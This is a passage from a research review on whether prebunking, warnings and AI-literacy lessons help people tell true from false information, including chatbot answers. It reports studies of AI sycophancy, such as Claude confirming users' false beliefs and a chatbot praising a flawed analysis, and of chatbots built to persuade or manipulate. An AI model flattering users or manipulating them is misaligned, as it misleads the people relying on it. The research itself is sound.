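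An independent meta-analysis, planned in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), could help settle the dispute. The plan commits the researchers to calculating changes in d′ and c for each experiment before combining them. It also warns that the most popular measure of discernment, the gap between average ratings of true and false news, is biased. As of June 2025, the project had reported only interim results. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented 13 experiments and said it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people discriminate or just make them more sceptical. None of the 13 tested an inoculation game or video, so even conclusive results from them would not have settled this dispute.

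Prebunking makes people reject manipulative content more often. It probably also slightly improves their ability to tell true items from false ones when the false items use the techniques they have learned about. The evidence for any improvement is much weaker when true and false items are equally obscure, and in that case the games have clearly increased suspicion. A chatbot's false answer to an obscure question is closer to the second case than the first.

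### Three videos about bad arguments

Biddlestone and colleagues tested three other videos, each about a minute long. Their experiment shows how easily a test can fail to distinguish discernment from doubt. They randomly assigned 1,603 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to watch one of the three videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn.

The *straw man* video shows two politicians arguing about children who skateboard in public places. One would leave the children alone unless they commit a crime, and the other tells the audience that this means supporting teenagers who run over old ladies. In the *whataboutism* video, a doctor on trial for selling grapefruit juice as a cure for a broken arm protests that another doctor sells apple juice for broken legs. Another video, set on a game show, illustrates *moving the goalposts*, which means changing what counts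 as proof after someone has met the original demand. One contestant argues that cows can't lay eggs because they couldn't make enough calcium for the shells. The other replies that this ignores a farmer who saw a cow lay an egg two weeks ago.

Everyone then rated how manipulative 12 social media posts were. Some posts contained one of the three fallacies, and others covered the same topics without it. The table shows how each video affected ratings of posts about its own fallacy, compared with the freezer-burn group.

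| Video | Fallacious posts rated more manipulative (d) | Sound posts rated more manipulative (d) | Discernment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | 0.29 | no significant change | 0.23 |
| Whataboutism | 0.22 | no significant change | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Moving the goalposts | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 (not significant) |

Only the straw man video clearly improved discernment between fallacious and sound posts. If the researchers had shown people only fallacious posts, all three videos would have looked successful, and the goalposts video would have ranked second. But its viewers, like the South class, found almost everything on the subject more manipulative.

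The example in that video may be partly responsible. The second contestant offers poor new evidence, which isn't a very clear case of changing the standard of proof. Viewers also reported arguing against this video much more than against the others, and Biddlestone and colleagues suggest viewers may have found it disagreeable or confusing. If so, a lesson with an unclear example can warn people without teaching them the skill.

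The videos' effects on fallacies they didn't target are harder to explain. The goalposts video improved discernment on whataboutism posts (0.19), and the whataboutism video improved it on goalposts posts (0.25), though neither clearly helped with its own fallacy. Biddlestone and colleagues interpret these gains as cross-protection. They also say that real arguments often contain several fallacies, so a post written to illustrate one may have contained another.

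Their other experiment, with 1,583 British participants, had similarly mixed results. Videos on polarization, conspiracy theories and fake experts all made people rate the relevant manipulative posts as more manipulative, but only the polarization video significantly improved discernment in the main analysis (d = 0.20). In a different statistical model, which allowed for differences between posts, all three videos improved discernment. Some of the "non-manipulative" posts were also questionable. One said that the oil company Exxon had discovered the damage from fossil fuels in the 1950s and paid for media stories to distract from it, which is a conspiracy theory even if it is true.

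Biddlestone and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies matter less than the videos' ability to reach many people, and that scepticism can motivate people to look for manipulation. They also acknowledge that distrust of reliable information may push people towards worse sources. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham go further and argue that refusing to believe something true can do more damage than believing something false. They compare a person who rejects the evidence for Covid-19 vaccines with one who believes that 5G towers cause the disease. Wide reach is an advantage only if the video works, and an advertisement that makes millions of people slightly more suspicious of sound arguments could be worse than showing no advertisement.

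### Finding a weakened example of a model error

Prebunking depends on signs that people can recognise. A wrong birthday or an invented court case usually contains no emotional language, scapegoat or false dichotomy, and there is no manipulator for a warning to expose. Stafford notes that people already disagree about whether ordinary misinformation has reliable surface signs. Fluent model errors are also usually plausible, and Biddlestone and colleagues cite research by O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) in which inoculation helped people detect new conspiracy theories only when the theories were implausible.

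A lesson could warn people about particular false claims. This might work for popular misconceptions that models repeat, but a teacher can't warn people about a new error before a model produces it.

Another lesson could use the confident tone and exact details of a false answer as its weakened example. But true answers also have these features, so a student who learned to treat them as warning signs would doubt and reject more true answers as well as more false ones.

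Flattery and agreement are more promising targets because they resemble a manipulation technique. Models tend to endorse what the user already believes, which is known as *sycophancy*. A teacher could have students show a chatbot a plan with an obvious flaw and watch it praise the plan. This might help them when they ask for feedback or pose a leading question. It wouldn't help with a neutral question about a drug dose. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is false, since the user may be right.

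The weakened example could also be a type of answer, such as an invented reference shown next to a real one. Students would learn to look up rare, exact details because models often get them wrong. This could improve discernment across a mixture of questions, because people would become more suspicious of the answers most likely to be false. But to choose between two references that look equally real, they would still need to look them up.

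### A proposal to inoculate people against AI failures

Komissarov makes the fullest case for applying inoculation to AI. The proposal responds to research by Sharma and colleagues (2026) on 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some of them, Claude confirmed users' false beliefs, passed moral judgement on people in their lives or wrote personal messages for them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The proposal therefore covers much more than factual errors, although one of its eight learning goals is to recognise and check made-up content.

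Komissarov suggests that learners go through three phases. First, they are impressed by the AI and trust it too much. Then it fails them in a way that matters, for instance by inventing a citation in work they hand in. Finally, with that embarrassment as a warning, they learn to decide case by case whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. Komissarov argues that telling students about hallucinations can't replace being fooled by one, and cites inoculation research in which people resisted persuasion better after meeting weakened counterarguments than after hearing only support for their own view.

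Komissarov acknowledges that this course differs from ordinary inoculation. The AI's distortions come from the way developers optimise it for users' approval, not from an intent to manipulate. The course also tries to build a new ability, whereas classical inoculation protects an attitude that people already hold. The course may also need much more time than a 90-second video.

The difference between an attitude and an ability is a bigger problem for the proposal than Komissarov acknowledges. When the aim is to protect an existing belief, more resistance means more success. A chatbot user needs to resist false answers and accept true ones, which come from the same source in the same style. Evidence that inoculation increases resistance therefore doesn't show that it would improve this kind of judgement. Students who have just been humiliated by an AI might learn when to trust it or just stop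 trusting it.

The proposal is sensible about what learners should practise, but Komissarov describes it as untested. The evidence so far comes from an online programming course that 57 students took in autumn 2025, with an AI voice agent as co-teacher. One student let the AI design a whole application, which then produced wrong results without any error message during a live demonstration. The student called this "humiliating" and afterwards designed the structure and wrote the tests without the AI. Another student asked for feedback on a data analysis, and the AI praised it without mentioning a basic design error that a classmate spotted immediately. The student who had asked for feedback then began routinely asking what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

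These are useful examples of what learning might look like, but there was no control group and no measure of trust before or after the course. Komissarov made the observations informally and knew which pattern the theory predicted. A second course, for adults with no AI experience, had no results yet.

Nahar and colleagues tested one part of an inoculation, the warning, with model answers. In their 2024 rating experiment, a warning seemed to make people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones. The experiment didn't include a weakened example or a refutation, so it can't show what the full method would add.

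According to Komissarov, a proper test would randomly assign people to the inoculation course, to lessons that only explain how AI fails, or to no course. It would measure how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability, observe their real decisions after a delay, and check whether practice with one kind of failure helps with others. The game studies suggest that the test should also include true answers that are as unfamiliar as the false ones.

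## How long training lasts and what it carries over to

People may not encounter a convincing falsehood until months after a course, and it will probably concern something the course didn't cover. Most results so far come from tests taken soon after a lesson. Fewer studies have tested people weeks or months later, and in those the benefit of training ranged from almost fully retained to undetectable.

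### Tests weeks and months later

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on prebunking with 11,759 Americans in total. The experiments tested a written message, the game *Bad News* and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The message was about a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the cause of global warming, and participants read the petition just before the test. After eight or nine days, some participants also got a "booster", which was the same message, a five-minute version of the game or a second video.

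Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested students after a longer delay. Students at a Swedish school played the game *Bad News* or attended a fact-checking workshop called News Evaluator in December 2023, and took the final test in April 2024.

The table also includes the follow-ups to three trials from earlier sections, which tested the Facebook tips in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, the Bihar school course that Amar and colleagues ran, and the CTRL-F lessons that Brodsky and colleagues studied. Effects are in standard deviations unless marked as points on a rating scale, and a dash marks a missing figure.

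| Training | Delay | Effect at first → later | Share left | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | 20 days (median) | 0.146 → 0.050 points | 34% | – |
| Tips, India online | Several weeks | 0.063 points → none detectable | – | – |
| Bihar course | About 4 months | 0.32 → 0.26 | 81% | 11% by the first test |
| CTRL-F | – | Gains maintained | – | 56% |
| Written message | 8 days | 0.74 → 0.38 | 52% | 24% |
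| Written message | 29 days | 0.74 → 0.28 | 38% | 48% |
| Written message, repeated | 29 days | 0.74 → 0.48 | 64% | 48% |
| *Bad News* | 9 days | 0.78 → 0.24 (not significant) | 31% | 33% |
| *Bad News*, with or without booster | 29 days | 0.78 → none detectable | – | 47% |
| Video | 29 days | 0.30 → 0.23 | 78% | 60% |
| Video, then a warning | 29 days | 0.30 → 0.26 | 87% | 60% |
| Video, repeated | 29 days | 0.30 → 0.25 | 85% | 60% |
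| Video, then an explanation | 29 days | 0.30 → 0.44 | 149% | 60% |
| *Bad News* or workshop, Sweden | About 3 months | No early test → none detectable | – | 36% |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because the tests measured different things. For the tips, the Bihar course and the video, they measured how well people told good items from bad ones. For *Bad News*, they measured only how unreliable people found manipulative posts, so some of what faded may have been general suspicion. For the written message, participants estimated a single fact, the percentage of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming, and the lesson included a message about that consensus.

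The most encouraging result comes from Bihar, where Amar and colleagues phoned a random subset of 2,059 students about four months after the course and found that they were still better at telling true health claims from false ones. The small drop in belief in true claims was no longer detectable. The effect on the students' judgement of sources held up less well, falling from 0.21 to 0.10.

In the American tips trial, the effect on mainstream headlines was also too small to detect by the follow-up. But people who had seen the tips still rated false headlines 0.080 points lower than people who had not, and the gap between their ratings of mainstream and false headlines was only 0.050 points wider. They must therefore have rated mainstream headlines about 0.03 points lower, compared with 0.046 at first. These estimates are noisy, but they give no reason to think that doubt about mainstream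 news fades faster than discernment.

Dropout makes several of the results harder to interpret. In the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, dropout was similar across groups, so comparisons between the groups are probably fair for the people who stayed. Those who left may have been less interested and may have remembered less. The video's first effect comes from 5,703 people, but its later effects come from the 2,220 who completed every session, so the differences between the first and later effects may partly reflect who was measured. Only 994 of the 2,278 CTRL-F students took the delayed test.

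The Swedish result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The researchers planned for 1,000 students, which would have let them detect an effect of about 0.33, but only 459 completed both tests, and just 79 of those were in the control group. The study could have missed an effect as large as the one that remained in Bihar. The school's administrators also assigned the classes, so Nygren and Efimova don't call the study fully randomized. The result closest to a success was that students from the workshop came to trust a genuine Facebook post slightly more than the control group did (p = 0.056).

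### Forgetting the lesson

Maertens and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to forgetting. People can use a lesson only if they remember it when they see a doubtful post. They forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so the effect should shrink in the same way, and a reminder should restore it. Motivation also matters, but mostly because people who care about the subject remember more of the lesson.

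The written message fits this account well. It lost about half its effect in the first eight days and much less over the next three weeks. A month later, people who had read it twice could answer more questions about it than people who had read it once (d = 0.74), but they were no more motivated to resist misinformation. They also kept more of the original effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

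Taking a test right after training may help people remember it. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues) tested a video with 503 people and a game with 673. Two days after the video, people who had also rated posts immediately after watching it were still better than a control group at spotting untrustworthy posts (d = 0.42). People who rated posts for the first time two days after the video were no better than the control group (d = 0.01).

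Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues compared the game *Bad News* with *Tetris* in groups of 151, 194 and 170 people. According to *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefit of *Bad News* had worn off after two months, but lasted three months when people took repeated tests during that time.

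Most of the durability figures come from people who took a test soon after their training, which may itself have prolonged the effect. This includes people in the tips, Bihar and CTRL-F trials, and those who retained 78% of the video's effect after 29 days. When Maertens and colleagues gave the later test to separate groups who hadn't taken an early one, the video's effect was no longer significant within two weeks. People who see a prebunking advertisement on YouTube don't usually take a quiz afterwards, so the shorter duration is probably closer to what a public campaign could expect.

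An early test doesn't guarantee a lasting effect, though. The online participants in India also rated headlines right after reading their tips, and their improvement still disappeared. To help them remember, students in Bihar had a review of earlier material in each session and summary sheets to take home, as well as a test. Amar and colleagues can't say which of these features mattered.

### What would count against the memory account

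If forgetting explains the decline, people who remember more of a lesson should also perform better. Three results don't fit this neatly.

People who also played the short version of *Bad News* remembered the original game better than people who played only once (d = 0.54), but after 29 days neither group showed a detectable effect on ratings of manipulative posts. The experiment averaged 135 people per group, so it could have missed a small benefit.

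With the videos, gains in recall did not match gains in discernment. Watching the original video again raised recall by 0.66 questions out of 12, but discernment was almost the same as without a booster (0.25 against 0.23). Another video, which explained emotional language again but left out the warning and the dramatic music, raised recall by 0.54 questions. Discernment in that group was 0.44, well above the original effect. A video that only warned people about manipulation produced no significant gain in recall, but discernment was about the same as after repeating the original.

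Remembering the lesson therefore can't be all that matters. The explanatory video may have worked better because it taught people something they had missed the first time. Researchers could test this by showing the video to people who had never seen the original. If they did as well as people who had, the video would be a better lesson, and its success would be little evidence about the effect of reminders.

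The students in Bihar improved without remembering the theory. At the first test, they were better than the control group at judging health claims, but no better at answering questions about the media and psychological biases they had learned about in class at least two months earlier (p = 0.64).

A defender of the memory account could reasonably answer that people can remember how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, without being able to explain it. The recall tests were also crude. In one, for example, participants had to say whether the video had covered the role of fear and outrage. But if any lasting improvement counts as memory, no result could contradict the account. Testing the account requires a measure of memory separate from success at the task.

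Maertens and colleagues found that recall was one of the best predictors of how well people resisted misinformation, but this correlation doesn't show that better recall caused the resistance. Attentive people probably remember more of a video and also read posts more carefully.

A short reminder takes little effort and is worth trying, especially one that explains the skill again. The evidence that training effects fade is stronger than the evidence that reminders work by restoring a fading memory.

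### From new examples to daily life

Training transfers most easily to new items of the same kind. In the video experiments, participants saw news stories that the video hadn't mentioned, in either an emotional or a neutral version. People who had watched the video told the versions apart better, even after a month. But both versions reported the same news, so the test measured whether people noticed loaded wording, not whether they could spot a false claim.

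Results for *Bad News* are less promising with real-world headlines. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

The best evidence of transfer to *new topics* comes from Bihar. The health lessons there had avoided party politics because the state government was a partner. India held a general election between the two tests, and Amar and colleagues added political stories that had gone viral during the campaign to the second test. Students who had taken the course were 0.31 standard deviations better at telling the true stories from the false ones. They rejected more false stories, while their belief in true ones hardly changed (−0.01), which is consistent with better discernment.

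The topic wasn't entirely new to the students, since the lessons had discussed media bias and the scapegoating of minorities. Still, the result is impressive for six hours of teaching. The benefit also seems to have spread to the students' parents and guardians, who were 0.27 standard deviations better at judging health claims, perhaps because they had seen the handouts or talked about the homework.

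Narrower lessons may be easier to remember. Maertens and colleagues suggest this as a reason the message about one petition had a longer-lasting effect than the game about six techniques. Narrower lessons may also be less useful elsewhere. Remembering the message perfectly would prepare someone well for the petition and perhaps for similar claims about climate scientists, but the experiment didn't test whether the message helped with anything else.

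There is less evidence on whether training carries over to *new media*. People who learned from a video could apply the lesson to written posts, and the Bihar students took their second test by phone after learning in a classroom. Both groups still judged short claims or news items. None of these follow-ups tested people on a chatbot's answers.

The hardest kind of transfer is unprompted use in daily life, and the results are mostly disappointing. In the American tips trial, browsing records showed no measurable change in visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites. In Sweden, students took a workshop on tools such as Google and reverse image search. When they were tested three months later on posts they could have looked up, 13% said they had used one of these tools or another aid, compared with 15% of the control group.

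The Bihar students reported checking facts more often than the control group. But they knew by then that checking was the right answer, and nobody observed whether they did it.

### A month of help from a chatbot

A chatbot could in principle supply the repeated practice that short courses lack, by discussing doubtful stories with people whenever they come across one. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed people who did this for four weeks. They recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

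Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one, they first judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two made by AI. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and was instructed to persuade them of the right answer. After up to nine exchanges about each item, they judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

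The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items it discussed. People who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. The researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so people could safely follow its advice. The study therefore can't show whether they would have noticed its mistakes.

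However, participants' unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 percentage points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real news stayed about the same, so participants had become worse at telling fake items from real ones.

The study cannot establish that the chatbot weakened participants' skills, although Rani and colleagues sometimes write as if it had. As they acknowledge, there was no control group that did the same tasks for a month without a chatbot. Participants may have become bored with judging headlines. They were also probably tired by the end of a 40-minute session, and the later sessions ended with six items instead of four. Any of these could have lowered their scores even if the chatbot did no harm.

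The judgements at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people made them before that day's conversations. Accuracy on them was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but this could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). So people recovered at least partly between sessions, which is consistent with tiredness or short-term reliance explaining much of the decline. There was no sign that they had learned to spot fakes, but even this is uncertain because the study had no control group, and people working alone might have got worse still.

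Participants' own impressions were unreliable. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of them as people who began sceptical of the chatbot and came to feel that it was teaching them. One complained at first that it didn't cite its sources, but by week four said it had taught them the habit of comparing several credible sites. Another described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking.

The chatbot's style might affect how well people do without it. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* reports that people did better alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked focused questions, and worse after those in which it gave away the answer. A tutor that asks questions could plausibly help, but the study didn't assign people to different styles. Guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the conversations (r = 0.46) than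 after them (r = 0.29), so the chatbot may have questioned people who were already doing well and lectured those who had got the answer wrong. Rani and colleagues also compared many styles across a small sample, so some of the correlations are probably coincidences. A trial that randomly assigned people to a questioning chatbot, an answering one or none could settle whether questioning helps and whether using a chatbot does any lasting harm.

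## Warnings and lessons about how language models fail

Most of the training described so far taught people to judge websites, headlines and social media posts. A more direct approach is to tell people how language models go wrong. In the trials below, this ranged from a one-line warning to a two-hour lesson. Several of these treatments changed what people knew about chatbots or how they used them, but there is much less evidence that any made people better at telling a chatbot's false answers from its true ones.

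### The warning on the screen

Chatbots often come with a notice that they can be wrong. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three cases. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. After reading it, they could change their answer. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

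Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The estimate of the notice's effect is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of switching. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it. The students moved towards that advice about half as much as people in earlier research on advice-taking.

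The trial can't show whether the notice helps people catch errors, because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. A student who switched therefore wasn't making a mistake. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the notice were somewhat more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). They may have thought a little harder, even though they reached the same decisions.

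### Urging people to be sceptical

A stronger warning tells people what to do about the errors. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments at Paderborn University with 131 people in all. In two, participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were real or made by AI. Everyone first sorted 216 images alone, then had advice from a simulated AI in a second session. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

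Everyone read that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. A randomly chosen group also read that some errors would be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. In the table, advice counts as rejected if the person's answer differed from it.

| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
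|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 14% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
| Be sceptical | 56% | 15% | 1.19 | 0.45 |

These rough values of d′ and c are almost identical. The appeal to scepticism barely changed how people used the advice.

Peters and Scharlau mainly measured how much the advice improved people's sorting compared with the first session. Sorting improved by 0.85 d′ units in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, summarises this as scepticism tending to worsen performance, which is stronger than the overall figures support. One clearer sign of harm was that the sceptical group gained slightly less from the advice when it was right (1.4 against 1.5), a difference less likely to be due to chance.

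The instruction came only once, before the task, and people may have stopped thinking about it. Peters and Scharlau mention a trial by Metzger and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot didn't change attitudes to its answers. In another, by Bo and colleagues (2024), a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce over-reliance. The warning in the 2024 rating experiment by Nahar and colleagues appeared with every answer and seemed to help a little. So when a warning appears may matter, but these trials differed in many other ways.

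### An easy task where warnings helped

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the best results for warnings. In three experiments, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mixture of colours, with one colour making up 60% of the cells. Participants then diagnosed more pictures without the AI.

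In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Another group read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make errors. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the type of picture that the AI got wrong.

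| Warning | With the AI: warned, not warned | After the AI: warned, not warned |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13%, 29% | 7%, 19% |
| General warning | 17%, 30% | 14%, 28% |
| General warning, repeat experiment | 32%, 35% | 15%, 24% |

The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer of these errors than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The group that read "80% correct", which conveys the same information, fell in between, at 20%. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

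In the first two experiments, the warned participants rejected more wrong advice but made about as few mistakes as the others when the AI was right. This looks like better discernment, which the Paderborn appeal failed to produce. The most likely reason is that the task was so easy. People in the third experiment who worked without the AI misdiagnosed only 4% of the same pictures, so anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong. The Paderborn participants could also see the images, but were much worse at sorting them without help. A reader who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug is in an even worse position, because nothing on the screen shows the right answer.

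Even on this easy task, the warning didn't work reliably. In the third experiment, it made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group did not do significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, whereas the unwarned group did. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups with each other, and they did not differ significantly.

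### A four-minute text in Estonia

A short text can explain why a model makes errors and what kinds to expect. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a text on final-year high school students in Estonia. All the students read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The lesson group then read several more pages. On average, the lesson group read for about four minutes in total and the control group for just under one minute.

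The extra pages explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and gave advice on writing a good prompt. They described its trouble with logic and with facts about the physical world, and showed screenshots of real mistakes. In one, ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. The text also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident when it is wrong, and that it can explain quantum physics well and then fail at a simple puzzle. It ended by advising readers to ask more than once, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere.

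The students then tried eight maths puzzles written for children aged roughly 12 to 14. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real GPT-4o answer, including its reasoning. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they declined, they chose from four other answers, so anyone who rejected a right answer necessarily got the puzzle wrong.

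Some of the errors were visible in ChatGPT's reasoning. One puzzle asked which of several objects was the heaviest, and more than half of the students accepted ChatGPT's answer even though its reasoning gave one object a weight of −200 grams.

Puppart and Aru excluded six of the 42 students who finished because they had rushed, which left 19 in the lesson group and 17 in the control group. The lesson group accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lesson group rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025, d = 0.78). The lesson text therefore had no clear effect on over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

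Five of the six excluded students had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text. Excluding them removed hasty readers from the lesson group but not from the control group, which, if anything, should have made the lesson look more effective than it was.

### Working out discernment from the averages

The Estonian averages are enough for a rough calculation of d′ and c. Each student judged four wrong answers and four right ones, so the 19 students in the lesson group made 76 judgements of each kind, and the 17 in the control group made 68.

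| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 30 of 68 (44.1%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Lesson group | 39 of 76 (51.3%) | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 0.37 | 0.15 |

For the lesson group:

d′ = z(0.513) − z(0.368) = 0.033 − (−0.336) = 0.37

c = −[0.033 + (−0.336)] ÷ 2 = 0.15

For the control group:

d′ = z(0.441) − z(0.191) = −0.148 − (−0.874) = 0.73

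c = −[−0.148 + (−0.874)] ÷ 2 = 0.51

The lesson group rejected more wrong answers, but its rejections of right answers increased about two and a half times as much. Its discernment was lower than the control group's.

The calculation shows more rejection and no evidence of better discernment, but it does not establish that the text halved students' discernment. Even if every judgement were independent, the difference of 0.36 in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.31, so chance could easily have produced it. Averages for a whole group can also differ from the average of individual students' scores.

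The extra rejection lowered accuracy on this test. The control group made the right decision about ChatGPT's answer 63% of the time and the lesson group 57%, even though half of the answers were wrong, which should have favoured suspicious students. If only one answer in ten had been wrong, and students had accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as before, the control group would have been right 77% of the time and the lesson group 62%.

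The lesson may simply have put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. Over-reliance did fall by seven percentage points, but the sample was too small to show whether that fall was real. Students with the control group's discernment and the lesson group's criterion would have accepted about 42% of the wrong answers and rejected about 30% of the right ones. The lesson group accepted 49% and rejected 37%, which is close enough for a general aversion to remain a reasonable explanation.

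The students' response times suggest the same thing. Students who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that slow thinking protects people. But students who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them. The lesson group spent no longer on its decisions than the control group.

### Why earlier texts seemed to work

Puppart and Aru report that two earlier texts did reduce over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) gave people a short warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute AI literacy text, which also reduced under-reliance. If that result is right, their readers became more discerning and not just more suspicious.

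The simplest explanation for the different results is chance. In the Estonian study, the 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, so a text that worked quite well could have produced the same data.

The content of the texts may matter too. Chiang and Yin's warning described when to expect errors, so someone who noticed that a case was unusual could become more suspicious only of that case. The Estonian text listed so many kinds of error, and stressed so strongly that they come without warning, that a student might reasonably have become suspicious of everything. It did mention that ChatGPT is weak at maths and logic, but every question on the test was of that type, so this didn't help students tell right answers from wrong ones.

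Students also had little chance to use the tips. The test showed a fixed screenshot, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT the same question again, and its reasoning was already on the screen. The test measured whether reading the text made them better at finding a flaw in an argument, but the text gave them no practice at this.

Puppart and Aru suggest that people may also trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments. A chatbot can produce a page of plausible working instead of just a label such as "positive", but that working also gives a careful reader more places to find a mistake. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same text, then showing some people bare answers and others answers with explanations.

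### Choosing which questions to ask

People can also avoid some errors by not asking a chatbot questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested this idea with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw images, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions.

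For higher-risk questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average intention was 3.12 out of 5 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons made no detectable difference for lower-risk questions. The preprint of *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* also reports that both lessons increased people's knowledge of ChatGPT and lowered their trust in its answers.

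This is a more selective change than the one in Estonia. People became warier where mistakes can do serious harm, which is where more doubt makes the most sense. But they judged questions rather than answers, so the trial didn't test whether they could tell if a particular piece of medical advice was true. It also measured what people said they intended to do, just after a lesson that had made the preferred response fairly clear. Not asking a model is probably better for someone who would call a doctor instead, but may not be for someone who would do nothing.

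### Playing the part of a model in training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act out how a language model is trained. In their 15-minute exercise, called LLMimic, players first choose the most likely next word in a sentence. They then learn to answer questions by imitating example answers, and finally pick whichever of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher. A running score shows how well the "model" is learning. Short explanations introduce ideas such as hallucination, and several examples show how a model can use emotion or personal details to persuade.

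In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned American adults to the exercise or to a video on the history of AI. Each of the 274 people in the final sample then talked with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular reason, and the third helped people book a hotel while promoting certain options. Participants knew the payments were imaginary.

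The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the exercise (95% confidence interval 4% to 65% lower). The percentage drop in the number of people persuaded would be smaller. If half of the control group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the trained group would have been.

Trained participants were less persuaded by all three chatbots, including the one raising money for children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise seems to have built a general resistance that doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. They also see signs of discernment. Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than untrained ones did. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. But the two payment comparisons leave out everyone who refused to pay, and the researchers don't report a test of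 whether the differences could be due to chance.

The exercise teaches more about how models work than any of the warnings do, and it changed behaviour as well as questionnaire scores. But resisting a sales pitch is a different task from noticing a wrong date, because a person can refuse to donate without finding any false statements.

### Teaching people not to lead the chatbot

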